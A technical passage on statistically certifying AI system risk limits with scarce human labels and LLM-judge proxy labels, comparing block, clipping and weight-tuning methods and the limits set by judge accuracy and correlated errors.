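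$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The margin is now proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$. It equals Hoeffding's only when $\sigma$ has its largest possible value, half the width of the range. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove the corresponding large-sample result for a two-sided interval closely related to this bound. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of the betting method.

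The gambler doesn't know $\sigma$ but can estimate it from the values seen so far. In the version used by Einbinder and colleagues for variables between $A$ and $B$, the stake $\nu_i$ is the best choice above with $\sigma^2$ replaced by the estimate $\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2$, but never more than $1/(B-A)$. The estimates of the variance and the mean after $i$ values are

$$\hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{1/4+\sum_{j\le i}(W_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{1+i}, \qquad \hat\mu_i=\frac{1/2+\sum_{j\le i}W_j}{1+i} .$$

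A poor variance estimate leads to bad stakes and a loose bound, but the bound is still valid because the game at the true risk is fair for any stakes chosen before each bet.

The cap of $1/(B-A)$ on the stake prevents the capital from becoming negative. For $W$ the cap is $1/3$, although $1/2$ would also be safe if $r$ is at least 0, because $W$ never exceeds 2. With few labels, the cap seriously loosens the bound. The best stake in the running example would be about 0.71, which would give a bound of about 0.102 by the formula above. The cap matters until the operator has about 1,300 human labels. It also raises the minimum number of labels needed for certification. When there are no failures and the proxy flags nothing, the block method needs 71 human labels to certify a limit of 0.10 at $\delta = 0.10$, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 22.

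At 300 labels, adding the proxy lowers the betting bound from about 0.12 to 0.108. The exact binomial bound, computed from the same human labels without the proxy, is tighter at 0.104.

The complete block method is as follows:

1. Choose $\alpha$, $\delta$, the proxy and the order of the thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
2. At the first threshold, compute $L_i$ and $G_i$ for the human-labelled outputs and $\tilde G_j$ for the proxy-only ones.
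3. Form the blocks and compute $W_1,\dots,W_n$.
4. Compute the betting bound with the full $\delta$.
5. If the bound is below $\alpha$, certify the threshold and repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next one. Otherwise stop and return the last certified threshold.

For a system that withholds answers, only the released outputs count, so both $n$ and $N$ change from one threshold to the next.

### The clipping method for pass/fail losses

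Grouping outputs into blocks sacrifices the exact binomial bound for pass/fail losses. $W$ doesn't follow a binomial distribution, and neither does $L-G$, which takes three values. Einbinder and colleagues restore the two-valued form by replacing the $-1$ of a false alarm with zero. The clipped difference,

$$(L-G)_+ = \max(L-G,0) ,$$

is 1 for a miss and 0 for everything else.

Clipping can only raise the average, so the risk satisfies

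$$R = E[G]+E[L-G] \le E[G]+E[(L-G)_+] .$$

Both terms on the right are probabilities of simple events. $E[G]$ is the probability that the proxy flags an output, and $E[(L-G)_+]$ is the probability that it passes a failure. The two events cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up to that of either happening:

$$P(G=1)+P(L=1,G=0)=P(L=1\text{ or }G=1) .$$

The clipping method thus bounds the share of outputs that fail or that the proxy flags. This share equals the true risk plus the false-alarm rate, or $0.08+0.01=0.09$ in the running example.

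The procedure at each threshold is:

1. Divide $\delta$ in advance into $\delta_1$ for the proxy's average and $\delta_2$ for the misses.
2. Count the flagged outputs among the $N$ proxy-only ones and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound on the flag rate at level $\delta_1$.
3. Count the misses among the $n$ human-labelled outputs and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound on the miss rate at level $\delta_2$.
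4. Add the two bounds. If the sum is below $\alpha$, certify the threshold and go on to the next one in the fixed order. Otherwise stop and return the last certified threshold.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies risk control to language-model judges, gives a short proof that each Clopper-Pearson bound is valid. Low counts are less likely when the true rate is higher. If the true rate is above the bound, the observed count must therefore be so low that the probability of a count that low or lower was below $\delta$. Such counts occur with total probability at most $\delta$. The sum in step 4 can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is too low, which has probability at most $\delta_1+\delta_2=\delta$.

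Einbinder and colleagues recommend making $\delta_1$ much smaller than $\delta_2$. With 30,000 proxy labels, a strict confidence level raises the bound on the flag rate only slightly, which leaves most of $\delta$ for the miss rate. For small samples they used $\delta_1=0.01$ and $\delta_2=0.09$. In the running example, 2,100 flags among 30,000 answers then give a bound of 0.0735 on the flag rate, and six misses among 300 give a bound of 0.0355 on the miss rate. The sum is 0.109, so the threshold fails. Dividing $\delta$ equally would have given 0.112.

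This is worse than the 0.104 from the human labels alone. The threshold passes only if the sample contains unusually few misses, which happens about 20% of the time, compared with a little under 40% if the operator ignores the proxy. More labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the bound approaches 0.09 rather than 0.08 as both samples grow. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01, a safe threshold with a true risk of 0.095 would almost never pass in a large sample.

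Suppose the proxy still misses 2% of answers but never flags a good one, so that its flag rate is 0.06. The bounds are then 0.0633 and 0.0355, their sum is 0.099, and the threshold now passes. Over repeated samples it would pass a little under 60% of the time, roughly three times as often as when the proxy wrongly flagged one answer in a hundred.

The operator could subtract the false alarms instead of ignoring them, but that would require a lower confidence bound on their rate and a third share of $\delta$. With only three false alarms in the sample, the gain is negligible. If the operator moved 0.03 of the allowance from the misses to the false alarms, the bound on the miss rate would rise by 0.0025 and the amount to subtract would be 0.0022. Einbinder and colleagues suggest looking for a bound that handles the three-valued difference directly, which would make clipping unnecessary.

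Clipping's one statistical advantage is that it reduces the variance. If $p_1$ is the miss rate and $p_2$ the false-alarm rate, the variance of the difference falls from $p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2$ to $p_1-p_1^2$, or from 0.030 to 0.020 in the running example. The estimate becomes more precise but is biased upward. With few labels, the gain in precision can outweigh the bias if false alarms are rare enough.

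### Risks that rise and fall

Both methods use fixed-order testing, so they don't need the risk to fall steadily as the threshold becomes stricter. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one in the list, regardless of the risk at later thresholds.

This argument requires the bound to be valid only at each threshold individually. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) stresses that the betting bound has this property but does not hold at all thresholds simultaneously. Reusing the same human labels at every step of a fixed order is still valid, although it makes the bounds strongly dependent on one another.

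A risk that rises and falls can still reduce power, because the procedure may stop at an unsafe stretch and never reach a useful safe threshold beyond it. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by starting at several places in the list and dividing $\delta$ equally among the starting points. With five starting points and $\delta=0.10$, each run would use 0.02, much more than the 0.001 each threshold would get if $\delta$ were divided among a hundred thresholds.

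The candidates can also be policies instead of thresholds on a single score. *When to Forget* (2026) applies fixed-order testing to policies for editing the context of AI agents on long tasks. Each policy has to keep two risks below 0.20, with a total failure probability of 0.05. The procedure tests each risk with an exact binomial test at level 0.025 and stops at the first policy that fails either test. If it certifies no policy that makes edits, the agent's context stays unedited.

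### The photograph test

Einbinder and colleagues compared the methods on the photograph task described earlier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The parameter being calibrated controlled the size of the sets of possible labels. They chose $\delta=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.15$, the latter requiring the sets to contain the correct label at least 85% of the time. They used 25,000 photographs for testing and divided another 25,000 into human-labelled and proxy-only samples, repeating the experiment over 100 random splits.

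The proxy was the classifier's own top guess, which could miss failures but never raise false alarms. This made the test an ideal case for the clipping method, because the method's target was exactly the true risk.

With human labels alone and the smallest sample size, 130, an exact binomial bound certifies a setting only if at most 13 of the 130 sets lack the correct label. The observed failure rate must therefore be 10% or lower to certify a limit of 15%. In the experiment, this approach stayed within the limit but was overly cautious, and its results varied widely between splits.

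At small sample sizes, the clipping method did better than both human labels alone and the block method with the betting bound. As the number of human labels increased, the block method did better than the other two. Both new methods kept the risk within the limit as often as guaranteed.

The block method produced smaller sets with a normal approximation than with the betting bound, but with the approximation it exceeded the risk limit in 18% of splits at 130 labels, as mentioned earlier. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 10%, the probability of 18 or more violations in 100 independent trials would be only about 1%.

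### The film-review test

The other experiment tested a risk that does not necessarily fall steadily. The language model Phi-3-Mini read film reviews piece by piece and judged whether they were favourable. To save computation, it could stop reading once its confidence passed a threshold set separately for each point in the review. A review counted as a failure if the model would have classified it correctly after reading all of it but got it wrong by stopping early.

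An average over all reviews could hide a high failure rate among those where the model stopped very early. The experimenters therefore required a failure rate below 0.10 among the reviews stopped by any given point, with $\delta=0.01$. Changing a threshold changes which reviews are in these groups, so the risk can go up or down.

They used half of the human labels to find promising thresholds and the other half to test them. They started the test with no early stopping, then introduced the thresholds one at a time, beginning with the latest point in the review. At each step they checked the bound for every affected group, and they stopped testing at the first bound that was too high. The same language model labeled 50,000 more reviews with about 93% accuracy.

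With 300 human labels, the clipping method allowed earlier stopping than human labels alone at most points, and its results varied less. The block method with the betting bound never stopped early, partly because of the cap on the stakes. Only 150 labels remained for the test, and each group often had fewer. For a group with no failures and no flags, the betting bound needs at least 141 human-labelled reviews to fall below 0.10 at $\delta=0.01$, while an exact binomial bound needs 44.

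When 4,000 human labels were available, again with half used for testing, the clipping method lost its advantage. The block method now allowed earlier stopping than using human labels alone, and did about as well as the normal approximation, which had allowed the earliest stopping in the smaller sample. All the methods kept the failure rate within the limit in this experiment, even the normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee.

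The false alarms may have contributed to the clipping method's decline. If the proxy label was the model's verdict on the full review, it would flag every review where the early and full verdicts differed. It would never miss a failure, but it would raise a false alarm whenever the early verdict was right and the full one wrong. The clipping method counts every false alarm as a failure, however many human labels are available.

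### Which method to use

For pass/fail losses, the two experiments favour the clipping method with a few hundred human labels and the block method with a few thousand. Einbinder and colleagues draw the same line. The exact position depends on the false-alarm rate, however, and neither method is sure to beat human labels alone. In the running example with 300 labels, neither does:

| Method | Typical bound | Passes at $\alpha=0.10$? |
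|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, exact | 0.104 | No |
| Block method, betting bound | 0.108 | No |
| Clipping method | 0.109 | No |
| Clipping method, if the proxy made no false alarms | 0.099 | Yes |

The normal approximation gave 0.093 for the same data, so requiring a finite-sample guarantee removes all of the proxy's apparent benefit here. The exact binomial bound does not apply to losses that are not pass/fail, and the block method is the natural choice for them. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the betting bound was the tightest of the valid bounds for such losses.

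*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) observes that prediction-powered methods help mainly when $N$ is large and the predictor is fairly accurate. It proposes betting on the predictions rather than on the labelled data, to gain power when $N$ is smaller or the predictor is less accurate.

The operator has to choose a method before seeing the calibration results. If the operator computed all three bounds at the full $\delta$ and kept the lowest, the probability of certifying a bound that is too low could exceed $\delta$, because an error in any one of the three would be enough. A rough false-alarm rate from a small pilot sample can guide the choice, as long as the operator doesn't reuse the pilot labels for certification.

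## How proxy errors affect power

The proxy in the running example agrees with people on 97% of answers, but neither finite-sample method could certify the threshold using it. How much a proxy helps depends on both the bound and the pattern of the proxy's errors, which the agreement rate summarizes poorly.

### Average error, disagreement and correlation

When people call a judge biased, they may mean any of three things:

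- **Average error** is $E[L-G]$, which for pass/fail losses is the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. An uncorrected proxy average is wrong by this amount.
- **Disagreement** is how often $L$ and $G$ differ on individual outputs, which is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate.
- **Correlation**, written $\rho$, measures how closely $G$ follows $L$ from one output to the next. It is 0 if the proxy's verdicts are unrelated to the true losses.

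A proxy can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table compares four judges of a system with a true risk of 0.08. The last column assumes plentiful proxy labels and gives the number of human labels needed at full proxy weight, relative to the number needed with no proxy.

| Judge | Average error | Disagreement | Correlation | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.01 | 3% | 0.79 | 0.41 times |
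| Passes every answer | 0.08 | 8% | None | Same |
| Flags a random 8% of answers | 0 | 15% | 0 | 2 times |
| Always gives the wrong verdict | −0.84 | 100% | −1 | 4 times |

The judge that flags answers at random is useless even though its average error is zero, and relying on it fully doubles the labelling work. An operator could get a perfect proxy by reversing the verdicts of the judge that is always wrong, although that judge looks far worse.

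A judge can agree with people on nearly every output and still be useless. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% is compatible with zero average error and zero correlation. If 1% of outputs are failures, for example, a judge that flags a random 1% agrees with people 98% of the time. Averaging a judge's scores without correcting for its errors can also mislead, even when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated pass/fail judges and tested their uncorrected scores for differences where none existed. Even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance), the tests gave false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

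For the corrected estimate, an error that is the same on every output costs nothing. Suppose a judge that rates severity scores every answer too high by $c$. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\tilde G_j+c)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G_i-c)=\hat R_{\text{corr}} .$$

The offset cancels in every sample, so the variance doesn't change. It also cancels within each $W_i$ of the block method.

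A pass/fail proxy can't have a constant offset, because $G$ is always 0 or 1. Its average error comes from mistakes on particular outputs, which, unlike a constant offset, reduce precision. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that balancing the examples in a judge's prompt removed its inflated acceptance rate but not its unreliability on individual items. The human-labelled sample already corrects for the inflation, but the unreliability determines how many labels that correction needs.

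### The variance for pass/fail losses

Let $a$ be the miss rate and $b$ the false-alarm rate. The mean of $L-G$ is $a-b$. Since $(L-G)^2$ is 1 whenever the proxy is wrong and 0 otherwise, its mean is $a+b$. Subtracting the square of the first mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(L-G)=a+b-(a-b)^2 .$$

For a fixed disagreement rate $a+b$, the variance of the proxy's error is largest when $a=b$, so that the errors cancel on average. After correction, such a balanced proxy is therefore worse than one that makes the same number of errors all in one direction. With 3% disagreement the variances are 0.0300 and 0.0291, so the balanced proxy needs about 3% more human labels. With 20% disagreement they are 0.20 and 0.16, so it needs about 25% more. Balanced errors vary more because they include both 1 and $-1$, while the errors of a proxy that only misses are all 0 or 1.

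Real judges usually make one kind of error more often than the other, but the imbalance is too small to matter much. In *SLMJury* (2026), which compares small language models as judges, roughly 60–65% of the best three judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. At 10% disagreement, an imbalance of this size lowers the variance by less than 1%. Balancing a judge's misses and false alarms therefore doesn't improve precision unless it also reduces the total number of errors.

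### Break-even and rare failures

With plentiful proxy labels, the corrected estimate at full weight is more precise than human labels alone if $\mathrm{Var}(L-G)<\mathrm{Var}(L)$. For pass/fail losses with true risk $R$, the condition is

$$a+b-(a-b)^2<R(1-R) .$$

When all the rates are small, the squared terms are negligible and the condition is roughly $a+b<R$, which means the proxy has to be wrong less often than the system fails.

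With fewer proxy labels, the proxy must be better than this, because the noise in its own average also counts. Since $\mathrm{Var}(L-G)=\mathrm{Var}(L)+\mathrm{Var}(G)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)$, the general condition is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)>\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(G) .$$

In the running example, the proxy is wrong on 3% of answers and the system fails on 8%, so the proxy helps. It would hurt if the system failed on only 1% of answers and the proxy were still wrong on 3%, with misses on 0.2% and false alarms on 2.8%. The proxy would catch four in five failures, but $\mathrm{Var}(L-G)$ would be 0.0293 and $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ only 0.0099. Using the proxy would therefore nearly triple the number of human labels needed for the same precision, for example from 300 to about 890. A different split between misses and false alarms would barely change this ratio, because misses can't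 exceed 1% of answers.

Much less accurate judges can be useful when failures are common. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal question answering, people checked a language-model judge's verdicts on one model's answers. The judge agreed with them on only 88.3% of answers, missing a failure in 0.9% and raising a false alarm in 10.8%, but 28% of the answers were failures. The variance of the judge's errors is therefore 0.107, compared with 0.202 for the human labels, so this judge would nearly halve the number of human labels needed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different correction, where the judge reduced the variance most when the rate being estimated was near 50%.

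The finite-sample methods have even less power when failures are rare. To certify a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the block method needs about 900 human labels even when there are no failures and the proxy flags nothing, compared with 299 for the exact bound without a proxy. With large samples, the clipping method's bound approaches the true risk plus the false-alarm rate, which is 3.8% for the judge above. It would therefore almost never certify a limit of 2% or 3%, even though the true risk is 1%.

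Fixed-order testing usually runs into this problem early, because it starts at the strictest thresholds, where failures tend to be rarest. A proxy that saves labels at the threshold the operator hopes to reach may add noise at the thresholds tested before it. The true risk at those earlier thresholds is further below the limit, so the test may still pass with a wider margin, but strict thresholds also release fewer answers to check.

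### The best attainable gain

With a proxy weight $w$, the corrected estimate becomes

$$\hat R_w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i+w\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde G_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right) .$$

With plentiful proxy labels, the variance is $\big(\mathrm{Var}(L)-2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\big)/n$. This is smallest at $w=\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\mathrm{Var}(L)/n$. The effective number of labels is then the actual number multiplied by

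$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} .$$

In the running example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.62, the best weight is 0.84 and the gain is about 2.6, compared with 2.5 at full weight. For the judge that was wrong three times as often as the system failed, the best weight is 0.22. The proxy gives a gain of 1.2 at that weight, whereas at full weight it would triple the labels needed. These figures assume that the operator knows the best weight, so they are optimistic if the weight has to be estimated from the human labels. When proxy labels are limited, $\rho^2$ is multiplied by $N/(N+n)$, where $N$ is the number of extra proxy labels and $n$ is the number of human labels, so it halves when the two are equal.

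Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail losses and proxies, no unbiased estimator that uses only the two sets of scores can reduce the variance further. Their proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

The gain grows slowly at first. It is at most 1.25 at a squared correlation of 0.2 and 2 at 0.5, and a tenfold gain requires 0.9. In the running example, the proxy's disagreement would have to fall from 3% to about 0.8% for a tenfold gain. In Arawjo's simulations of standard hypothesis tests with 1,000 judge-scored items, the average gain was about 1.6 at a squared correlation of 0.4 and about 2.3 at 0.6. At 0.2, the gain in the worst setting was 1.06. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

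*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides sample-size formulas that an operator can use to plan the labelling from a guess at the correlation. Certifying a risk limit can take more labels than these formulas give, because finite-sample bounds are wider.

### Raising the proxy's accuracy step by step

Einbinder and colleagues measured the effect of proxy accuracy in their photograph task. They fixed the number of human labels at 130, used the clipping method, and gradually raised the proxy's accuracy from about 81% by replacing its wrong labels with the true ones.

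As accuracy rose, the sets of possible labels became smaller. The share of sets containing the correct label also varied less between random splits, and its average moved closer to the required 85%. The risk guarantee held at every level of accuracy. Since this proxy produced no false alarms, each replacement could only remove a miss. Average error and disagreement therefore fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

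Even with accurate proxy labels, the sets contained the correct label somewhat more often than required. Einbinder and colleagues attribute this to dividing $\delta$ between two bounds, but the small human sample probably matters more. If 130 human labels reveal no misses, the exact bound on the miss rate is still 1.8% at $\delta_2=0.09$, and using all of $\delta=0.10$ would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 130 labels, an operator can't reliably distinguish a perfect proxy from one that misses failures on 1% of outputs.

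### The factor-of-two ceiling

Operators often want to evaluate a new model that is at least as good as any available judge. For this case, Dorner and colleagues prove that no correction method can reduce the required number of human labels by more than half, however many proxy labels there are. Their theorem assumes that:

- the true loss and the proxy loss are both pass/fail;
- people label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores;
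- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

If $d=a+b$ is the disagreement rate, the last assumption is $R\le d\le 1/2$. The judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails. In the notation used here, the proof goes as follows:

1. Hold $R$ and $d$ fixed and vary the share of failures that the judge catches. Differentiating $\rho^2$ shows that it is largest at one of the extremes, where the judge catches either every failure or none.
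2. If the judge catches none, all its flags are false alarms and $\rho^2$ is at most $1/9$.
3. If the judge catches every failure, all its errors are false alarms and it flags a share $R+d$ of the outputs. Then
$$\rho^2=\frac{R(1-R-d)}{(1-R)(R+d)}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=(1-R)\left(1+\frac{R}{d}\right) .$$
4. This gain decreases as $d$ increases. Since $d$ is at least $R$, the gain is at most $2(1-R)$, which is less than 2.

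The gain gets close to 2 when failures are rare and the judge catches all of them but raises an equal number of false alarms. The best weight is then exactly one half. Full weight gives no gain with this judge or any other that meets the assumptions, because $\mathrm{Var}(L-G)$ is at least $d(1-d)$, which is no smaller than $R(1-R)$. An operator therefore has to reduce the proxy's weight to get a gain near 2.

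The theorem compares the evaluated model's success rate with how often the judge agrees with people, which can differ from the judge's own accuracy. The two are equal on true-or-false questions, where the judge answers each question itself and checks whether the model gave the same answer. With more answer options, the judge and the model can both be wrong but choose different answers, and the judge then correctly marks the model's answer as a failure. A judge slightly less accurate than the model can therefore agree with people more often than the model succeeds, so the ceiling doesn't strictly apply.

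### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues also used benchmark results to calculate $1/(1-\rho^2)$, the best-case gain, which assumes unlimited proxy labels and the ideal weight. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's answer in place of the correct one. The gain was below 2, often well below, except when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

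On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, using GPT-4's choices increased the effective number of labels by less than a factor of 2 for every model, though it came close for some. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, the factor was also below 2, even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, letting it report probabilities instead of single answers increased the gain for every model, as theory predicts. The gain slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. A version of the theorem also covers probabilities.

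All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current judges are much more accurate, but so are the systems they evaluate, and the ceiling depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's.

### When the ceiling lifts

A judge that is wrong less often than the system fails can save more than half the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the system, with $\varepsilon$ no greater than 1, the gain is at most $2/\varepsilon$. In the running example $\varepsilon$ is $0.03/0.08$, so the ceiling is 5.3. The expression in step 3 also applies to these judges if the system fails less than half the time, and it gives a tighter ceiling. For the running example that ceiling is 3.4, and the actual gain is 2.6. The legal judge also saves more than half the labels, with a gain of 2.3 and a ceiling of 2.4.

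The gain in the example is below 3.4 because two thirds of the proxy's errors are misses. When failures are in the minority and the operator uses the best weight, a miss reduces precision more than a false alarm does. If the entire 3% error rate came from misses, the gain would be 2.5. With the clipping method, false alarms do more harm than misses.

Extra information can make judging easier than answering. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave its judge the correct answer to each question, and the judge agreed with a human annotator on between 98% and 100% of the answers checked, depending on the type of question. If the system fails on 20% of questions, a judge with 98% agreement could multiply the effective number of labels by up to 8.8. If the system fails on only 2%, the same agreement could multiply it by slightly less than 2 at most.

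Giving the judge a correct answer doesn't always produce such close agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the judge received both the correct answer and a specific incorrect one. It agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of responses and with another on 86.0%, while the raters agreed with each other on 95.7%. Reference answers also take work to produce. That work is worthwhile when the operator can reuse them, for instance to test each new version of a model on the same questions, but new questions from users rarely come with reference answers.

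Dorner and colleagues mention two ways past the ceiling. Some tasks are easier to check than to do, even without a reference answer, and some have enough past data to train a specialised judge.

### Judges that share the model's blind spots

A judge can be strong overall but fail on the same questions as the system it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

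A judge that compares the system's answer with its own will pass any wrong answer that it shares. Suppose the judge and the system each get 20% of questions wrong and are both wrong on 15%. The 5% that only the judge gets wrong become false alarms. The number of misses depends on how often the two give the same wrong answer:

| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Misses | Disagreement | Best gain |
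|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 9% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 15% | 20% | 1.07 |

The judge has the same accuracy in every row. In the first two rows, its labels differ from human labels less often than the system fails, so the factor-of-two theorem doesn't apply, but the gain is still below 2. Because the shared errors show up in the human-labelled sample, they don't bias the corrected estimate and only reduce how much the proxy contributes.

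In the extreme case, the model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. On true-or-false questions, the judge then passes all of the model's wrong answers, and every answer it flags is actually correct. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain in this case is at most 1.125, provided the judge is right more than half the time.

Kim and colleagues found that uncorrected judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models. They advise measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates. An operator who replaces the system being evaluated should therefore not assume that the same judge will save as many human labels as before.

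Combining several judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. No voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes, so the panel would still disagree with people on more than 5% of similar outputs. If the system being evaluated failed less often than the panel disagreed with people, the factor-of-two ceiling would still apply.

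Choosing judges of different types or higher quality may not prevent them from sharing errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made many of the same errors as general language models, even when the language models were their vendors' higher-tier versions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent.

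## Learning the proxy or its weight from the same labels

The best proxy weight depends on how closely the proxy's losses follow the true ones, which an operator can learn only from human labels. Training the proxy on the task takes human labels too. Because they are scarce, an operator may want to use each one both to tune the proxy or its weight and to estimate the risk. With some precautions, this is safe in large samples, but it may not be safe in small ones.

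### The best weight, and the claim that tuning never hurts

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the proxy weight $w$ to prediction-powered inference and derived its best value for any number of proxy labels. With $N$ of them, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)-2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)}{n}+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight,

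$$w^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,G)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(G)} .$$

In the running example, having 30,000 proxy labels instead of unlimited ones lowers the best weight only from 0.84 to 0.83.

The variance is a parabola in $w$ with its minimum at $w^*$, so any weight between 0 and $2w^*$ gives a lower variance than the human labels alone. The operator therefore doesn't have to find $w^*$ exactly.

PPI++ estimates the covariance from the human-labelled outputs and $\mathrm{Var}(G)$ from all the outputs. As $n$ grows, the estimated weight approaches $w^*$, and its error stops affecting the variance. On this basis, Angelopoulos and colleagues promise intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". They also argue that anyone who trusts the ordinary interval can trust the tuned one.

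Their experiments support the claim at the sample sizes they tried. In simulations with 10,000 proxy-only examples, the tuned intervals were about as narrow as the full-weight intervals when the proxy was accurate, about as narrow as the labels-only intervals when it was poor, and narrower than both when it was middling. The Amazon data contained 1,596 parcels of land, so giving more of them human labels left fewer for the proxy's average. As the number of labels grew, full weight eventually became worse than human labels alone, but the tuned weight still beat both.

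### The cost of estimating the weight

The proof assumes a large $n$, but operators turn to proxies because $n$ is small. In the running example, the weight should be 0.84. Its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18 with 300 human labels, 0.44 with 50 and 0.70 with 20, so an estimate from 20 labels is nearly useless.

In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this worsens the estimate for two versions of PPI++, assuming unlimited proxy labels. The single-sample version uses all $n$ human labels both to set the weight and to estimate the mean. The cross-fit version splits the labels into halves, applies the weight from each half to the other, and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased because each weight is independent of the labels it is applied to.

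Write $C$ for the true covariance of $L$ and $G$, $\hat C$ for its estimate from $n/2$ labels, and $T$ for the expected value of $(L-E[L])(G-E[G])^2$. The exact variance of the cross-fit estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[(1-\rho^2)\mathrm{Var}(L)+\frac{E[(\hat C-C)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}+\frac{2T^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(G)^2}\right].$$

The first term is the variance at the best weight. The second is the increase due to error in the weight, and the third arises because the two halves' estimates depend on each other. The last two shrink relative to the first as $n$ grows, so large-sample theory leaves them out.

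For normally distributed data, $T$ is zero and the expected squared error of $\hat C$ is $(C^2+\mathrm{Var}(L)\mathrm{Var}(G))/(n/2-1)$. Tuning beats human labels alone only if $C^2$ is larger than this error, which simplifies to

$$|\rho|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}} .$$

The single-sample version estimates the covariance from all $n$ labels, so its threshold is $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that research on control variates had produced an equivalent result for this version by 1981. Their main addition is the exact formula for any distribution.

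Pass/fail losses with rare failures are harder than the normal rule suggests. The table gives the rule's thresholds and the effective number of labels in the running example, calculated with the exact formula. The proxy's correlation in that example is 0.79, far above every threshold.

| Human labels | Correlation needed, single-sample | Correlation needed, cross-fit | Effective labels, cross-fit weight | Effective labels, full weight |
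|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 10 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 50 | 120 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 620 | 740 |

With 20 labels, tuning the weight loses half of the information in the human labels. Tuning breaks even at about 50 labels and beats full weight only beyond about 1,300. It does poorly on small samples because they contain only one or two failures, and the estimated covariance depends almost entirely on those. If a sample contains twice as many flagged failures as expected, the estimated weight roughly doubles. Restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 would reduce the damage, but the exact formula would no longer apply.

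Mani and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. They repeatedly drew small samples from the AlphaFold protein data, where the proxy's correlation with the true labels was 0.81. Under the normal rule, tuning should help starting at 4 labels with the single-sample version and 8 with cross-fitting, but it helped starting at 10 and 20, respectively. On the galaxy images, the corresponding numbers were 6 and 12.

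The paper doesn't conclude that operators should avoid tuning. An operator can compare the options before labelling anything by roughly guessing how often the proxy flags outputs, and how often it is right when it does and when it doesn't, then putting these guesses into the formula. In the paper's illustration, the best choice at 20 labels depended on the guesses, while at 50 labels the tuned weight was best across the whole range of plausible guesses.

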